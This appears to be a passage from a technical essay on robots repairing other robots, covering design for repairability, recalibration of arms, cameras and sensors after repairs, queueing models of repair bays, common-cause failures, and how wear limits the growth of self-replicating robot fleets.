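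Customers may soon have better evidence, since Airbus and the chipmaker Texas Instruments have both bought UBTECH's Walker S2 robots. But MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, says UBTECH's work with such companies has so far been limited to pilots and concept tests.

### Designing robots for robots to repair

The success of battery exchange suggests that it may be easier to redesign a robot for easy repair than to improve the robot that repairs it. Engineers have several ways to make a robot easier to repair.

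A quick-release module attaches with a latch or clamp instead of a ring of small screws. Universal Robots already uses clamps at some joints of its larger arms. Where screws are unavoidable, they should all be the same size so the repair robot doesn't have to change tools. Captive screws stay attached to the cover when loosened, so they can't fall into the joint. Screws with a dry adhesive coating would also remove the need for liquid glue.

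A blind-mating connector connects as two parts come together. Tapered pins guide the halves into line, and one half can shift slightly to make up for a small misalignment. Many server disk drives connect this way when somebody slides them into a bay. In a robot's elbow, such a connector would make replacing the actuator and connecting its cables a single movement. Factory arms already do something similar with automatic tool changers. The arm leaves one gripper in a rack and locks onto another, and the power and air lines connect as the plates on the arm and gripper meet.

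Galar argues that designers should also make equipment "legible" to machines, with parts that a camera can identify without relying on context. A shiny surface that doesn't bother a technician may blind a camera, and a robot using an outdated model of the equipment may reach for where a part used to be before somebody moved it. Galar notes that the maintainability standard published in 2025 covers access, testing and procedures, but doesn't address whether a person or a machine does the maintenance.

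Boston Dynamics has gone further than most toward a humanoid that is easy to repair. It says that all of Atlas's limbs can come off and go back on in the field in under five minutes, and that it limited the number of motors to keep the robot simple. According to the launch announcement, this version also has far fewer unique parts than earlier ones, which would leave fewer procedures to learn for a repair robot whose skills transfer poorly to new tasks. For now, the company plans to train and certify its customers' human maintenance teams.

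Replacing a whole limb avoids delicate work on a robot that may be lying on the floor. But if the elbow actuator fails in an arm with seven joints, replacing the arm also takes six good actuators out of service. A person or robot still has to replace the elbow actuator afterward, but can do it at a bench, with good light and a fixture to hold the arm. Without that repair, a fleet would use up its spare actuators seven times as fast.

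The choice between exchange and repair also applies to parts as small as a finger. *RBO Hand 3* (2022) describes a soft, air-driven research hand designed to be easy for people to fix. Replacing a finger takes ten minutes. Patching a bulge in a damaged finger takes about three minutes of work and a little silicone glue, but the glue needs eight hours to cure. With a spare finger, the robot can return to work much sooner, while the glue on the damaged finger cures.

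Features that make a robot easier to repair also make it heavier. Suppose a quick-release coupling at the elbow adds half a kilogram 0.8 meters from the shoulder. When the arm is stretched out, the shoulder has to supply about 4 newton-meters more torque. If its average torque rises from 80 to 84 newton-meters, the shoulder gear's life would fall by about 14% under the cube rule for gear life, so the shoulder would need repair more often.

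Couplings can also make an arm less stiff. A twentieth of a degree of play at the elbow moves a gripper that is 0.6 meters from the joint by about half a millimeter, which is enough to matter for small connectors. Tighter couplings reduce the play, but they are heavier and harder for a robot to align. Each extra connector is also another part that can fail. Figure took the opposite approach and simplified the forearm of its latest humanoid.

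As long as people do the repairs, a maker has little reason to accept these costs just to help robots do them. Some features are useful either way. For example, a limb that comes off in five minutes also saves a technician time. Blind-mating connectors inside every joint are harder to justify, because a technician can plug in a cable in seconds.

### Repairing another robot or oneself

Robots will probably repair one another more easily than they repair themselves. To replace its own elbow, a robot would have to cut power to that arm, keep its other arm, cameras and computer running, and do the whole job one-handed. In the finger replacement, the robot relied on its second arm to get a better view as well as to handle parts.

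A robot repairing itself also has trouble reaching and seeing some of its own parts. An arm can't reach its own elbow, and a humanoid can't easily see the back of its shoulder. If it leans over to look, the part it is working on moves too. A second robot can stand wherever the view is best while a bench holds the broken one still. The second robot can also check the repair with its own sensors, since a robot with a faulty camera might miss a problem in its own repair.

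The examples of self-repair so far are modest. In 2019, a Japanese research group had a PR2, a two-armed research robot, tighten one of its own screws with a screwdriver. Roberts (2023), in *Our future could be full of undying, self-repairing robots*, points out that this works only for parts the robot can do without during the repair. Roberts also describes a soft robot from Belgium that researchers stabbed six times in the leg. It stopped for a few minutes while its skin closed, then walked away. Self-healing materials might one day be useful for seals, cable coverings and fingertips, but they don't restore a worn steel gear.

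Self-service makes more sense when the robot has a spare of the part it is removing, as the Walker S2 does with its second battery. Swapping its own battery also avoids interrupting another robot's work several times a day.

When robots repair each other, one robot's fault can spread to the others. If a repair robot's screwdriver delivers 30% too much torque, the robot could damage every elbow it installs until one fails and reveals the problem. Human technicians make such mistakes too, but robots that share software could make the same mistake in every workshop at once. A fleet would need to check its repair tools against an independent reference and test new repair procedures on a few robots before using them on the rest.

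## How a repaired robot regains its accuracy

A robot arm's controller calculates the position of the hand instead of measuring it directly. It reads the angle of each joint and uses a model of the arm, which includes the length of each link, the direction of each joint axis, and the encoder reading that counts as zero. A repair changes the arm but not the model. A new motor comes with its own encoder, whose zero is at a different point in the motor's turn. A new reducer meshes at a slightly different angle, and a replacement link may be a few tenths of a millimeter too long.

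The arm's length magnifies small errors in angle. If a joint is off by θ degrees and the hand is a distance r away, then

error at the hand ≈ r × θ × π / 180

If a robot's hand is one meter from a joint, an error of 0.1 degrees in that joint moves the hand by about 1.7 millimeters. Replacing a motor can cause a much larger error. If the reducer's ratio is 100 to 1 and the new encoder's zero is half a motor turn from the old one, the joint is off by 1.8 degrees and the hand by 31 millimeters.

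A repaired arm may still return to the same wrong place every time, which engineers would call repeatable but not accurate. Many factory arms need only repeatability, because a technician teaches them each position by steering them there. But after a motor swap, the taught positions are wrong too. Schneider Electric's *Troubleshooting* lists a large position error after a motor replacement as a sign that nobody has calibrated the robot.

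### Resetting the joint zeros

The first step is mastering, which means recording in the controller which encoder reading corresponds to each joint's zero position. The difficulty depends on what data the encoder has lost.

Many encoders track both the position within one motor turn and the number of whole turns. If the backup battery fails, the encoder loses only the count of turns. A technician can then move each joint to a mark on its housing and reset the count. The mark can be fairly rough because, with a gear ratio of 100 to 1, one motor turn moves the joint 3.6 degrees. Brooks Automation's *Setting the Encoder Zero Positions* prescribes this shorter reset after a battery failure because it preserves the exact zeros and all taught positions.

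After a motor replacement, the position within the turn is also unknown, and the marks are too crude to recover it. Even if they are lined up to within half a millimeter on a joint with a 100-millimeter radius, the joint can still be off by about 0.3 degrees, which moves the end of a one-meter arm by 5 millimeters. Brooks therefore requires a full calibration, in which the technician opens covers and uses three dowel pins to hold the arm in a known position.

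Quick mastering is a faster way to recalibrate the joint positions of a FANUC arm. According to DIY Robotics' *Quick Mastering Procedure*, it takes about an hour but works only if someone recorded a reference position before the fault. An unstaffed fleet should therefore record one for every robot while the robot is working correctly. DIY Robotics also warns that incorrect mastering can cause major collisions.

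The simple reset can go wrong. In *How to do fine calibration in ABB IBR 140 robot*, SH.Park describes an arm that still went to the wrong positions after its batteries had died and its owner had lined up all the marks. Someone on the forum suggested that a wrist joint might be a full revolution out, since the marks line up again after every turn.

Inserting the pins is one more delicate job for a repair robot. A designer could avoid most of this work by adding a second encoder on the output side of each actuator and storing that encoder's zero position in the actuator's memory at the factory. The only error left at that joint would come from how the actuator fits against the adjacent parts.

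### Fitting a model to the arm

Mastering may correct most of the error. *Control Architecture and Design for a Multi-robotic Visual Servoing System* (2025) cites an estimate that wrong zero positions cause more than 90% of a robot's position error. Kinematic calibration deals with what remains, and can also refine the zeros. The arm moves to many different poses while an outside instrument measures the position of its tip. A computer then looks for the link lengths, axis directions and joint offsets that best explain the measurements:

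minimize over θ: Σ ‖ p(q_m, θ) − y_m ‖²

Here q_m is the joint angles in pose m, y_m is the measured position of the tip, and p(q_m, θ) is the position the model predicts. θ now stands for all the unknown lengths and angles. Because the tip's position depends on the angles through sines and cosines, the computer can't solve for θ in one step. It starts from the design values, works out how a small change in each unknown would move the tip, makes the best correction, and repeats until the corrections become negligible.

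Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, calibrated a KUKA KR30, a factory arm with a reach of about two meters. Their instrument was a Leica AT960 laser tracker, which follows a reflector on the arm with a laser beam. They used 4,571 poses and checked each model on data that they had left out of the fit:

| What the model includes | Mean error | Largest error |
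|---|---|---|
| Position of the base and size of the tool only | about 7.6 mm | not given |
| True geometry of the arm | 0.102 mm | 0.384 mm |
| Also bending under load | 0.070 mm | 0.198 mm |
| Also expansion with room temperature | 0.059 mm | 0.189 mm |
| Also errors in the gears | 0.027 mm | 0.097 mm |

A robot that swaps servers would get nearly all the benefit from the geometric model. That model has 36 unknowns and each pose supplies three coordinates, so calibration would need at least 12 well-chosen poses, and more in practice to average out noise. The later refinements matter for machining, and they are harder to keep up to date because a new reducer has its own pattern of gear errors. Tobuschat and colleagues note that errors in strain wave gears can reach one arcminute, which is a position error of 0.3 millimeters at a distance of one meter. They also had the arm approach every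 pose from the same direction to avoid the effect of play in the gears, so a robot that approaches from different directions would be less accurate.

### Calibration with the robot's own sensors

A laser tracker is expensive and awkward to use with a humanoid, which shifts its base whenever it moves its feet. *Humanoid Robot Whole-body Geometric Calibration with Embedded Sensors and a Single Plane* (Nguyen, Bonnet and colleagues, 2025) uses a table instead. A TALOS humanoid pressed three steel fingertips against the tabletop in 31 postures, using the force sensor in its wrist to detect when all three were touching. If the robot's model of its own geometry is wrong, the tabletop's calculated height and tilt change from posture to posture. The computer adjusts the model until the contact points calculated for all the postures lie on one plane.

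Each contact took about two minutes, so the procedure took roughly an hour. In postures not used for the fit, the average height error fell from 9.89 to 4.54 millimeters. An error of that size is small enough for picking up a box, but too large for plugging in a connector without visual guidance.

In *OmniCalib*, Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026) at AGIBOT and Wuhan University calibrated the arms of an AGIBOT A3 Ultra using the depth camera in its chest. They first shifted the zero positions of all 14 arm joints by up to 0.58 degrees, as a repair might. The robot then observed its arms with the camera, and the researchers fitted the arms' design model to the camera's data. This method recovered every shift to within 0.006 degrees, an error that would move the tip of a one-meter arm by about a tenth of a millimeter.

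This result shows that the method can detect a change in a joint, but not that it finds the joint's true zero. The same fit placed the chest camera 9.81 millimeters and 0.93 degrees from its design position. A separate calibration with printed markers placed it 7.15 millimeters and 1.00 degrees from the fitted position, a difference comparable in size to the correction. The test also involved only one robot.

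Legs are harder to calibrate because the robot's cameras rarely see its feet. Lu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Constrained Lower-Limb Joint-Offset Calibration for Humanoid Robots*, had robots shift posture with both feet planted, which kept the feet in the same position relative to each other. This reduced errors in foot height from 4.26 to 2.20 millimeters on one model and from 8.03 to 1.43 on another. But the hip, knee and ankle bend about nearly parallel axes, so an error of half a degree in the knee can look almost the same as one in the ankle. To separate them, the researchers had one model stand with straight legs and assumed its knees were then at their design angle.

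### Cameras

A robot that uses a camera to guide its hand also needs an accurate record of the camera's position and angle relative to the arm. In Lu and colleagues' humanoid, the left wrist camera was off by 10.56 millimeters and 1.74 degrees. The angular error alone would shift the estimated position of an object 30 centimeters away by about 9 millimeters.

The usual remedy is to attach a checkerboard to the hand and photograph it in many poses. Because the pattern's dimensions are known, the computer can work out where the camera is. An operator has to repeat this whenever a camera moves, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard No More*, note that a robot's performance can deteriorate without warning after a camera shifts. Their method replaces the checkerboard with the robot's own body, as seen by a fixed depth camera. It located the camera to within 2 centimeters in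 76% of 25 placements, compared with 40% for a checkerboard routine with the same number of steps. This is useful for finding a robot's workspace again after a repair, but much too coarse for fitting a plug.

### Force and touch sensors

Most force sensors measure the tiny strain in a piece of metal, so they also respond when the metal expands with heat, as *Temperature Compensation Method of Six-Axis Force/Torque Sensor Using Gated Recurrent Unit* (2025) explains. The reading at zero force can drift enough that a robot needs recalibration before each run, according to *Real-Time Non-Contact Force Compensation for Wrist-Mounted Force/Torque Sensors in Haptic-Enabled Robotic Surgery* (2026). A robot can do this alone by holding its empty gripper in several orientations. The computer then separates the constant offset from the gripper's weight, which changes direction relative to the sensor.

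Checking the sensor's scale requires a known force. In *Contact mechanics and friction of soft materials* (2026), researchers pressed on a six-axis sensor through a reference sensor and used least squares to find the 36 numbers that convert the six-axis sensor's six voltages into three forces and three torques. A robot could instead lift a known weight.

Touch sensors are harder to replace, because control software trained with one sensor may not work with the next. In *DexSkin*, Wistreich, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a robot with soft touch-sensing skin on its fingers to turn a pen upright, and to turn it back if a person disturbed it. The robot recovered in all 20 trials with the original skin, in five with a replacement, and in 14 after the replacement was calibrated. To calibrate the skin, the researchers put it in a small airtight chamber and raised the air pressure, which pressed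 evenly on the whole surface. A repair workshop could automate this fairly easily, but the robot would still be worse at the task than before the repair.

Robots can't always do without touch sensing. In *Tac2Real* (2026), a robot inserted a peg in 91.7% of trials with touch sensing and in 6.7% without it. The sensor's gel pad was easy to damage, so a fleet using such pads would have to replace and recalibrate them regularly.

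### What to measure against, and who checks it

All of these procedures compare the robot with a reference, such as a pin, a table or a laser tracker. If the reference is wrong, the robot will be wrong too, even if its measurements all agree. TALOS estimates the table's height as part of the fit, but it assumes that the table is flat. If the middle of the table sags by 2 millimeters, the fit will treat the sag as an error in the arm. Robots calibrated on that table could agree closely with one another and share the same error.

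Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal such a mistake. *Laser-Tracker-Assisted Camera-to-Robot Calibration for Mobile Robots* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers repeatedly measured a printed mark on the floor, which showed how precise their system was but not how accurate. They later used a laser tracker to measure the accuracy. Better instruments need checking too. The manufacturer of Tobuschat and colleagues' tracker specifies an error of up to 33 micrometers along each axis at three meters, and changes in the air can add to that. Nguyen and colleagues had previously used a 20-camera system that needed a lengthy calibration before every experiment.

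A fleet without people could start with references that hardly change. Gravity gives every robot the same vertical direction, and a steel weight keeps its mass if it stays clean. For length, the fleet could keep steel bars with a ball fixed at each end. Steel expands by about 12 micrometers per meter for each degree Celsius, so a one-meter bar would grow by only 0.12 millimeters if the room warmed by ten degrees. By comparing three bars, the robots could usually identify one that had changed, unless the same accident had bent two of them. With only two bars, they could tell that one had changed but not which.

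The level of maintenance determines how accurate the reference must be. A robot that exchanges servers needs to be accurate only relative to the racks. If every rack is half a millimeter too wide, the robot can measure them and adjust. The same applies to exchanging modules among robots of one design. A fleet that makes its own parts has a stricter requirement, because a bearing from one plant has to fit a shaft from another. Its plants would need a shared standard of length accurate to a few micrometers, and instruments to compare their machines with it.

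### Robots that steer by sight

Robots that use cameras to guide their movements may need less of this calibration. If a camera shows both the gripper and the slot, the robot can keep reducing the gap between them without having the exact position of either one. The cheap, imprecise arms that replaced a gripper finger worked this way.

There is good evidence that, in some tasks, a learned controller can make up for imperfect calibration. *GR-VIP* (2026) describes a mobile robot that docks with millimeter-scale accuracy by comparing its current camera view with a view of the goal, even in places where it hasn't trained. In *Overcoming Imperfect Kinematics in Surgical Robotics Through Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Learning* (2026), a surgical robot could replay a recorded movement successfully in its original position but not elsewhere, because the recording included the arm's errors at that position.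 A learned controller that corrected its movements by sight worked much better when the position changed. *Screw Attention* (Magassouba, 2026) found that a small learned controller tolerated calibration errors at least as well as a conventional one.

A camera can't show how an arm will respond to a command until the arm moves. In *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-Time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with a learned controller that normally succeeded 98% of the time. When they tripled the stiffness of the arm's motor control, the success rate fell to 15%, although the first camera image was exactly the same. A repair that changes how a joint responds could cause a similar, though perhaps less severe, problem.

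The researchers had the robot calibrate its controller with a short self-test before each task. The arm makes 30 small steps, mostly moving along or turning about one axis at a time. The computer estimates how strongly and how quickly the arm responds, then adjusts every later command to compensate. Across several such changes, this raised the average success rate from 61.0% to 89.7% without retraining.

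Calibration also helps learned controllers when nothing has gone wrong. *SyncHeC* (2026) corrected the small delay between camera images and joint readings for six kinds of controller on six real tasks, which raised success by about eight percentage points. When an arm is moving at half a meter per second, an image 20 milliseconds old shows the hand 10 millimeters from its current position. Figure built field-calibration tools for its humanoids at BMW so that they would all perform alike, even though the job allowed an error of 5 millimeters.

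Steering by sight therefore works best when the robot can see both its hand and the target and has time to correct itself. Picking up a module, docking at a charger and sliding a server into its rails mostly meet these conditions. When the robot plugs in a connector behind a server, its hand may block the view, so it has to rely on touch or an accurate model for the last few millimeters. Walking also depends on good joint zeros, because the robot has to place its feet without looking at them.

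Absolute accuracy matters most when the target is a set of coordinates rather than something the robot can see. *Physically Constrained Kinematic Calibration for High-Precision Robotic Needle Guidance* (2026) describes a medical example, in which the arm was calibrated with the same model of laser tracker that Tobuschat and colleagues used. Machining is similar because the finished surface doesn't exist until the tool has cut it. A robot can learn to find a bolt by sight, but to machine a bearing seat it needs an accurate model of its arm or a separate instrument to guide the tool.

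## How much of its own labor a fleet spends on repair

A robot that is replacing another robot's elbow isn't replacing servers, and the repair wears its own joints. Fixing that wear takes robot time too, but the total time spent on repair is usually small.

### The maintenance load

Let w be the robot-hours of work in an average repair, counting every robot that takes part. If one robot works on an elbow for six hours and another spends two hours moving the broken robot and holding its forearm, w is 8. The maintenance load is the robot-hours of repair work needed per robot-hour of operation:

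ρ = w / MTBF

Suppose a fleet has U hours of useful work to do. Its robots fail U / MTBF times during that work, and the repairs take ρU robot-hours. The repairers also fail during those hours, which adds ρ²U hours of repair, and so on:

total hours = U(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = U / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is below 1, each round of repairs takes less labor than the one before, and the total labor is finite. If ρ is 1 or more, an average repair takes at least as many robot-hours as the repaired robot will run before it fails again, so the fleet gains nothing by repairing.

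The table compares a four-hour repair with a 40-hour one, since robots can take ten times as long as people. The last three columns divide a fleet of 100 robots, assuming that one robot starts repairing each broken robot as soon as it fails.

| w | MTBF | ρ | Total hours per 100 useful hours | Robots doing useful work | Robots repairing | Robots broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 1,000 hours | 0.4% | 100.4 | 99.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
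| 4 hours | 50 hours | 8% | 108.7 | 85.2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 40 hours | 1,000 hours | 4% | 104.2 | 92.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 40 hours | 50 hours | 80% | 500 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |

A fleet can sustain slow repairs or frequent failures, but not both. Small changes also matter much more as ρ approaches 100%. With an MTBF of 50 hours, lengthening the repair from 40 to 45 hours raises ρ from 80% to 90% and halves the share of running time left for useful work, from 20% to 10%. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, the same delay reduces that share by half a percentage point.

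Failed repairs have a similar effect. If a 40-hour repair had the gripper-finger replacement's 75% success rate, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the average repair would take 53 hours. With an MTBF of 50 hours, ρ would then be 107%, and the fleet could not keep up with its own repairs.

Repair work may also be harder on a robot than its normal job. Bererton and Khosla (2002), in *An analysis of cooperative repair capabilities in a team of robots*, compared the productivity of robot teams with and without mutual repair, and found cases where the ability to repair was unlikely to be worthwhile. Stancliff, Dolan and Trebi-Ollenu (2005), in *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, objected that this analysis left out the effects on the repairer, which has to put off its own task and runs an extra risk of failing. In their example of robots crossing Mars,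 a single repair exposes the repairer to about three-quarters of the failure risk of a full day's driving.

If an hour of repair causes k times as many failures as an hour of ordinary work, a fleet with load ρ needs ρU / (1 − kρ) hours of repair to deliver U useful hours, so kρ has to stay below 1. At a load of 4%, raising k from 1 to 3 increases the repair hours only from 4.2% to 4.5% of the useful hours. At a load of 80%, a k of 1.25 is enough to leave the fleet no time for useful work, because each hour of repair creates another hour of repair.

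### A plausible load for a data-center robot

A robot's total upkeep load is the sum of several kinds of work. The table below takes the upkeep robot assumed earlier, with an MTBF of 645 hours for broken parts, and adds battery exchange, restarts and a periodic overhaul.

| Job | Robot-hours each time | How often | Load | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery exchange | 0.05 | Every 4 hours | 1.25% | Work time is a maker's claim, interval is assumed |
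| Restart or similar help | 0.46 | Every 35 hours | 1.31% | Measured on 96 robots, with people nearby |
| Replacing a broken module | 10 | Every 645 hours | 1.55% | Both assumed |
| Overhaul of the arm | 100 | Every 30,720 hours | 0.33% | Interval is a maker's schedule, work time is assumed |

In total, repairs take about 4.4% of the fleet's running time. If every job took three times as long, they would take about 13%, still leaving most of that time for useful work. On these numbers, a shortage of repair labor is unlikely to stop a fleet in a data center, but it might stop one outdoors. With the 24-hour MTBF that researchers measured for field robots two decades ago, ten-hour repairs would take 42% of the fleet's running time, and 24-hour repairs would take all of it.

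The work time is the least certain input, because robots have hardly ever repaired other robots outside demonstrations. In *A Robot Capable of Autonomous Robotic Team Repair*, Davis et al. (2016) knew of only three projects in which a team of robots built from different kinds of modules could repair one of its members, and one of those focused on diagnosing the faulty module. Failure rates are better known, at least for factory arms.

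### Failures the fleet can't fix

So far, every broken robot has returned to work. In practice, some failures will be beyond the fleet, such as a cracked frame, a fault that no robot has learned to repair, or a part that has run out. Let u be the share of failures that are permanent for one of these reasons. If each robot fails once per MTBF on average, the fleet loses robots at a rate of u / MTBF, and after t operating hours per robot the share still in service is

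exp(−ut / MTBF)

With u = 10% and an MTBF of 1,000 hours, half the fleet is gone after about 6,900 operating hours, or a little over ten months at 8,000 hours a year. On average, a robot lasts 10,000 hours and is repaired nine times before it has a failure that can't be repaired.

Reducing u to 1% extends the half-life to 69,000 hours, or almost eight years. Raising the MTBF to 10,000 hours has the same effect, but it also cuts the number of repairs to a tenth, whereas reducing u slightly increases it.

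This decline does not show up in the maintenance load. A fleet with an MTBF of 1,000 hours and four-hour repairs spends 0.4% of its running time on maintenance and looks nearly self-sufficient. But if it can't repair 10% of failures, it needs 80 new robots a year to keep 100 in service.

Broken robots can slow the decline by supplying parts. If a humanoid's frame cracks, most of its actuators still work and can go into other robots. This helps only with failures that come from a shortage of parts, and the salvaged actuators have already used up some of their life. Removing and testing them also takes robot-hours.

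The decay formula assumes a constant failure rate. *Resilient Coverage* (2019), a study of how to choose robots for monitoring an area, uses a more general version in which each robot's failure rate can vary over time:

R = exp(−∫ λ(τ) dτ)

Here R is the chance that the robot works throughout the period, and λ(τ) is its failure rate at time τ. A rising rate is more realistic for an old fleet, although *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that much of the research on fault-tolerant robot swarms has focused on sudden breakdowns.

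Suppose the rate of permanent losses starts at the same level as before but rises linearly, doubling by 10,000 hours. Half of the fleet is then gone after 5,400 hours instead of 6,900, and only a tenth is left after 13,700 hours instead of 23,000. A forecast based on the fleet's first year of losses would therefore overestimate how many robots survive later.

Nobody has measured u for a robot fleet. It depends on the mix of faults, which changes as robots age, so a repair system that can handle 99% of the faults in new robots may handle a much smaller share in old ones.

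### Waiting for a repair bay

Broken robots may also have to wait for a repair bay. A workshop has a limited number of bays, each with a hoist, a stand to hold the broken arm, and something to calibrate against. Waiting doesn't add to w, because nobody is working on the robot, but it keeps the robot out of service.

Engineers have a standard model for this. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, starts with c machines and one repairer. Each working machine fails at a rate λ, which is 1 / MTBF, and the repairer finishes repairs at a rate µ. In the long run, the number of working machines must rise from k − 1 to k as often as it falls from k to k − 1. If p_k is the share of time that exactly k machines work, then

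p_(k−1) × µ = p_k × kλ

Applying this step repeatedly gives

p_k = p_0 × (µ/λ)^k / k!

and p_0 follows because the shares must add up to 1.

A repairer that is never idle can keep at most µ/λ machines running. If one robot does each repair, µ/λ equals 1/ρ. A bay can support 25 running robots at a load of 4%, but only 1.25 at 80%. One of those 1.25 has to work in the bay, which leaves the equivalent of 0.25 robots for other work.

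Random variation makes it a bad idea to build only as many bays as the average requires. Take a fleet of 100 robots with an MTBF of 1,000 hours and repairs that average 40 hours. Any working robot can do repairs, so the only limit is the number of bays. On average, 3.8 bays would be busy if no robot ever had to wait. The version of the model with several repairers gives these results:

| Bays | Average wait before the repair starts | Average number of robots running |
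|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55 hours | 91 |
| 5 | 13 hours | 95 |
| 6 | 4 hours | 96 |

With four bays, the average robot waits longer for repair than the repair takes. A fifth bay cuts that wait by about three-quarters. The extra bay is idle much of the time, which can look wasteful to anyone who judges the workshop by how busy it is.

Sharing repair bays also raises output. In an example from the lecture notes, ten repairers maintain 60 machines, each of which runs for two days on average and takes half a day to repair. The plant makes 35.3 parts a day when each repairer looks after a separate group of six machines, and 39.7 when all ten share all 60, close to the maximum of 40 that ten repairers could support. Sharing helps because a repairer with a separate group is sometimes idle while machines in other groups wait. A fleet gets this benefit only if its repair robots can work on every type of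 robot, and at a large site the time spent moving broken robots to a central workshop would cancel some of it.

In the model with one repairer, the results depend on the average running time between failures but not on how much that time varies. Wrists could fail at random or nearly all wear out at around 6,000 hours without changing the results, as long as the robots fail independently and their ages are well mixed. The results do depend on how much repair times vary, because one very long repair delays every robot waiting behind it.

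### Failures with a shared cause

The robots in a new fleet are mostly close in age. If 100 robots arrive in one delivery and do the same work, their wrists will tend to wear out in the same few months. A single event or flaw can also disable several robots, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Possible causes include a bad batch of bearings, a faulty software update, a power surge or a miscalibrated repair tool.

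Suppose 40 robots in the 100-robot fleet have wrists from a bad batch, and all 40 fail in the same week. With the usual four already broken, 44 robots are out of service, and the other 56 keep failing at the normal rate. A workshop with six bays needs about 19 days to reduce the number of broken robots to ten, and one with four bays needs roughly two months. The fleet also needs 40 good wrists, which it may not have if the spares came from the same batch.

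Calculations that assume independent failures can therefore be far too optimistic. PTC's *Active Redundant Systems*, a help page from an engineering-software company, describes two identical units, each with a mean time to failure of 1,000 hours, either of which can do the job alone. Without repair, both units will have failed after 1,500 hours on average. If a repair takes half an hour, that average rises to a million hours. PTC calls this an ideal theoretical case.

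The average life of such a pair is

1.5 × MTBF + MTBF² / (2 × MTTR)

and it depends heavily on the repair time. For two robots that repair each other in 40 hours, it is 14,000 hours. If each repair has to wait 1,000 hours for a part, it is only 2,000 hours, barely better than no repair at all.

A small share of common-cause failures does similar damage. If 1% of each unit's failures also disable the other, a shared failure occurs every 100,000 hours on average. The pair with half-hour repairs would last about 91,000 hours instead of a million, and faster repairs would hardly extend that.

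The Mars example has the same weakness. Two robots had to survive a six-day journey, and Stancliff and colleagues compared ways to make that more likely. Two robots with no spares failed in about 3,240 of a million missions. Adding a third robot reduced this to eight, and giving the original two a spare module and the ability to repair each other reduced it to six. But the calculation ignores almost all simultaneous failures and assumes that a single spare can replace any kind of module. If a software fault stopped every robot in one mission in 10,000, it would add 100 failures per million, and the difference between six and eight would no longer matter.

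A software fault that stops every robot is worse than a bad batch of parts, because no robot is left to start the repairs. Operators can try out changes on a few robots first, spread each batch of parts across the fleet, and keep some robots switched off with an older version of the software. Buying robots of two different designs would protect against more kinds of fault, but would double the number of repair procedures to learn and split the stock of spares.

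### Can the fleet grow faster than it wears out?

If robots also build robots, the fleet can replace its losses and perhaps grow. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from Forethought, argues that robots and factories using current physical technology could "self-replicate about once per year" if AI did all the cognitive work. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* assumes that a robot working around the clock lasts three years.

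Forethought's summary of the argument states the one-year figure without a robot lifetime. The effect of wear depends on whether that year already includes building replacements for worn-out robots. If it does, no correction is needed. If it is only the time the robots would take to build as many again, scrapping has to come off the growth rate:

net growth rate = ln 2 / T − 1 / L

T is the doubling time without scrapping and L is the average life of a robot, both in years. With T = 1 and L = 3, the fleet's growth rate is 0.69 − 0.33 = 0.36 per year, so the fleet takes 1.9 years to double instead of one. With T = 1 and L = 1, the fleet shrinks.

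This formula assumes that robots are equally likely to fail at any age. If every robot lasted exactly three years, the doubling time would be only 1.2 years, because most robots in a fast-growing fleet are too young to have worn out. In both cases, the break-even life is about 17 months, which is how long an average robot needs to contribute one new robot's worth of production.

| Robot life | Doubling time if failures strike at any age | Doubling time if all robots last equally long |
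|---|---|---|
| No wear | 1 year | 1 year |
| 10 years | 1.2 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | Shrinks | Shrinks |

A robot that runs 24 hours a day for three years operates for 26,280 hours. With an MTBF of 1,000 hours, a fleet would have to repair about 96% of failures for its robots to last that long on average. Todd's three-year robot lifetime therefore implies either very reliable robots or a very capable repair system.

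Todd also assumes that maintenance costs another 33% of a robot's purchase price each year. Todd thinks car owners could easily spend 10%, and robots are more complex than cars. Most cars are parked nearly all day, though, so the figure for a robot that never stops could be higher. For a $10,000 robot, the purchase price comes to about $0.40 per working hour, and maintenance roughly doubles the hourly cost.

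Less than a tenth of Todd's maintenance budget would pay for robot labor, which costs about 3.5 cents per working hour if the repairer costs $0.80 an hour and the load is 4.4%. Nearly all the rest would go to parts. If the factories that build new robots also had to make those parts, the growth rate would fall by another 0.33. Together with a three-year life, that would lengthen the doubling time to more than 20 years, or more than ten if all robots lasted equally long. The robots would still spend over 95% of their running time on useful work.

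These results are probably too pessimistic for a whole economy, because they treat all of its capital as if it wore out like a robot. Most of an industrial economy's capital is buildings and machines that last much longer. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. Even with construction delays, doubling takes well under two years. Doubling would take 20 months if the economy reinvested only half of its output.

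Binder's estimate subtracts wear. The first part of the series behind it, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses official depreciation rates, which statisticians estimate from the ages at which companies retire their assets. At those rates, equipment loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures lose 2% to 4%. Running machines for longer hours might wear them out faster, but even with plants working around the clock apart from realistic downtime, the extra wear lowers the growth rate only from 85% a year to about 82.5%.

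The robots are the least certain part of the calculation. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a price of $30,000 each and gives them no separate lifetime. This uncertainty hardly affects the result, because making robots uses only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing economy. If g is the growth rate and δ is the share of robots that wear out each year, factories must build g + δ new robots a year for every robot in service. With g = 0.79 and an assumed δ of 0.15, they must build 0.94. A three-year life raises this to 1.12 and a one-year life to 1.79, so robot production would need less than 3% of output even if every robot wore out in a year.

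In another case in the series, robots and computing both cost ten times as much, and the economy still doubles in 1.5 years. By the same arithmetic, robots that sold at the original price but lasted only about two months would burden the economy no more than that tenfold increase. The comparison assumes that the rest of the economy can supply that many robots and that other robots have time to install them.

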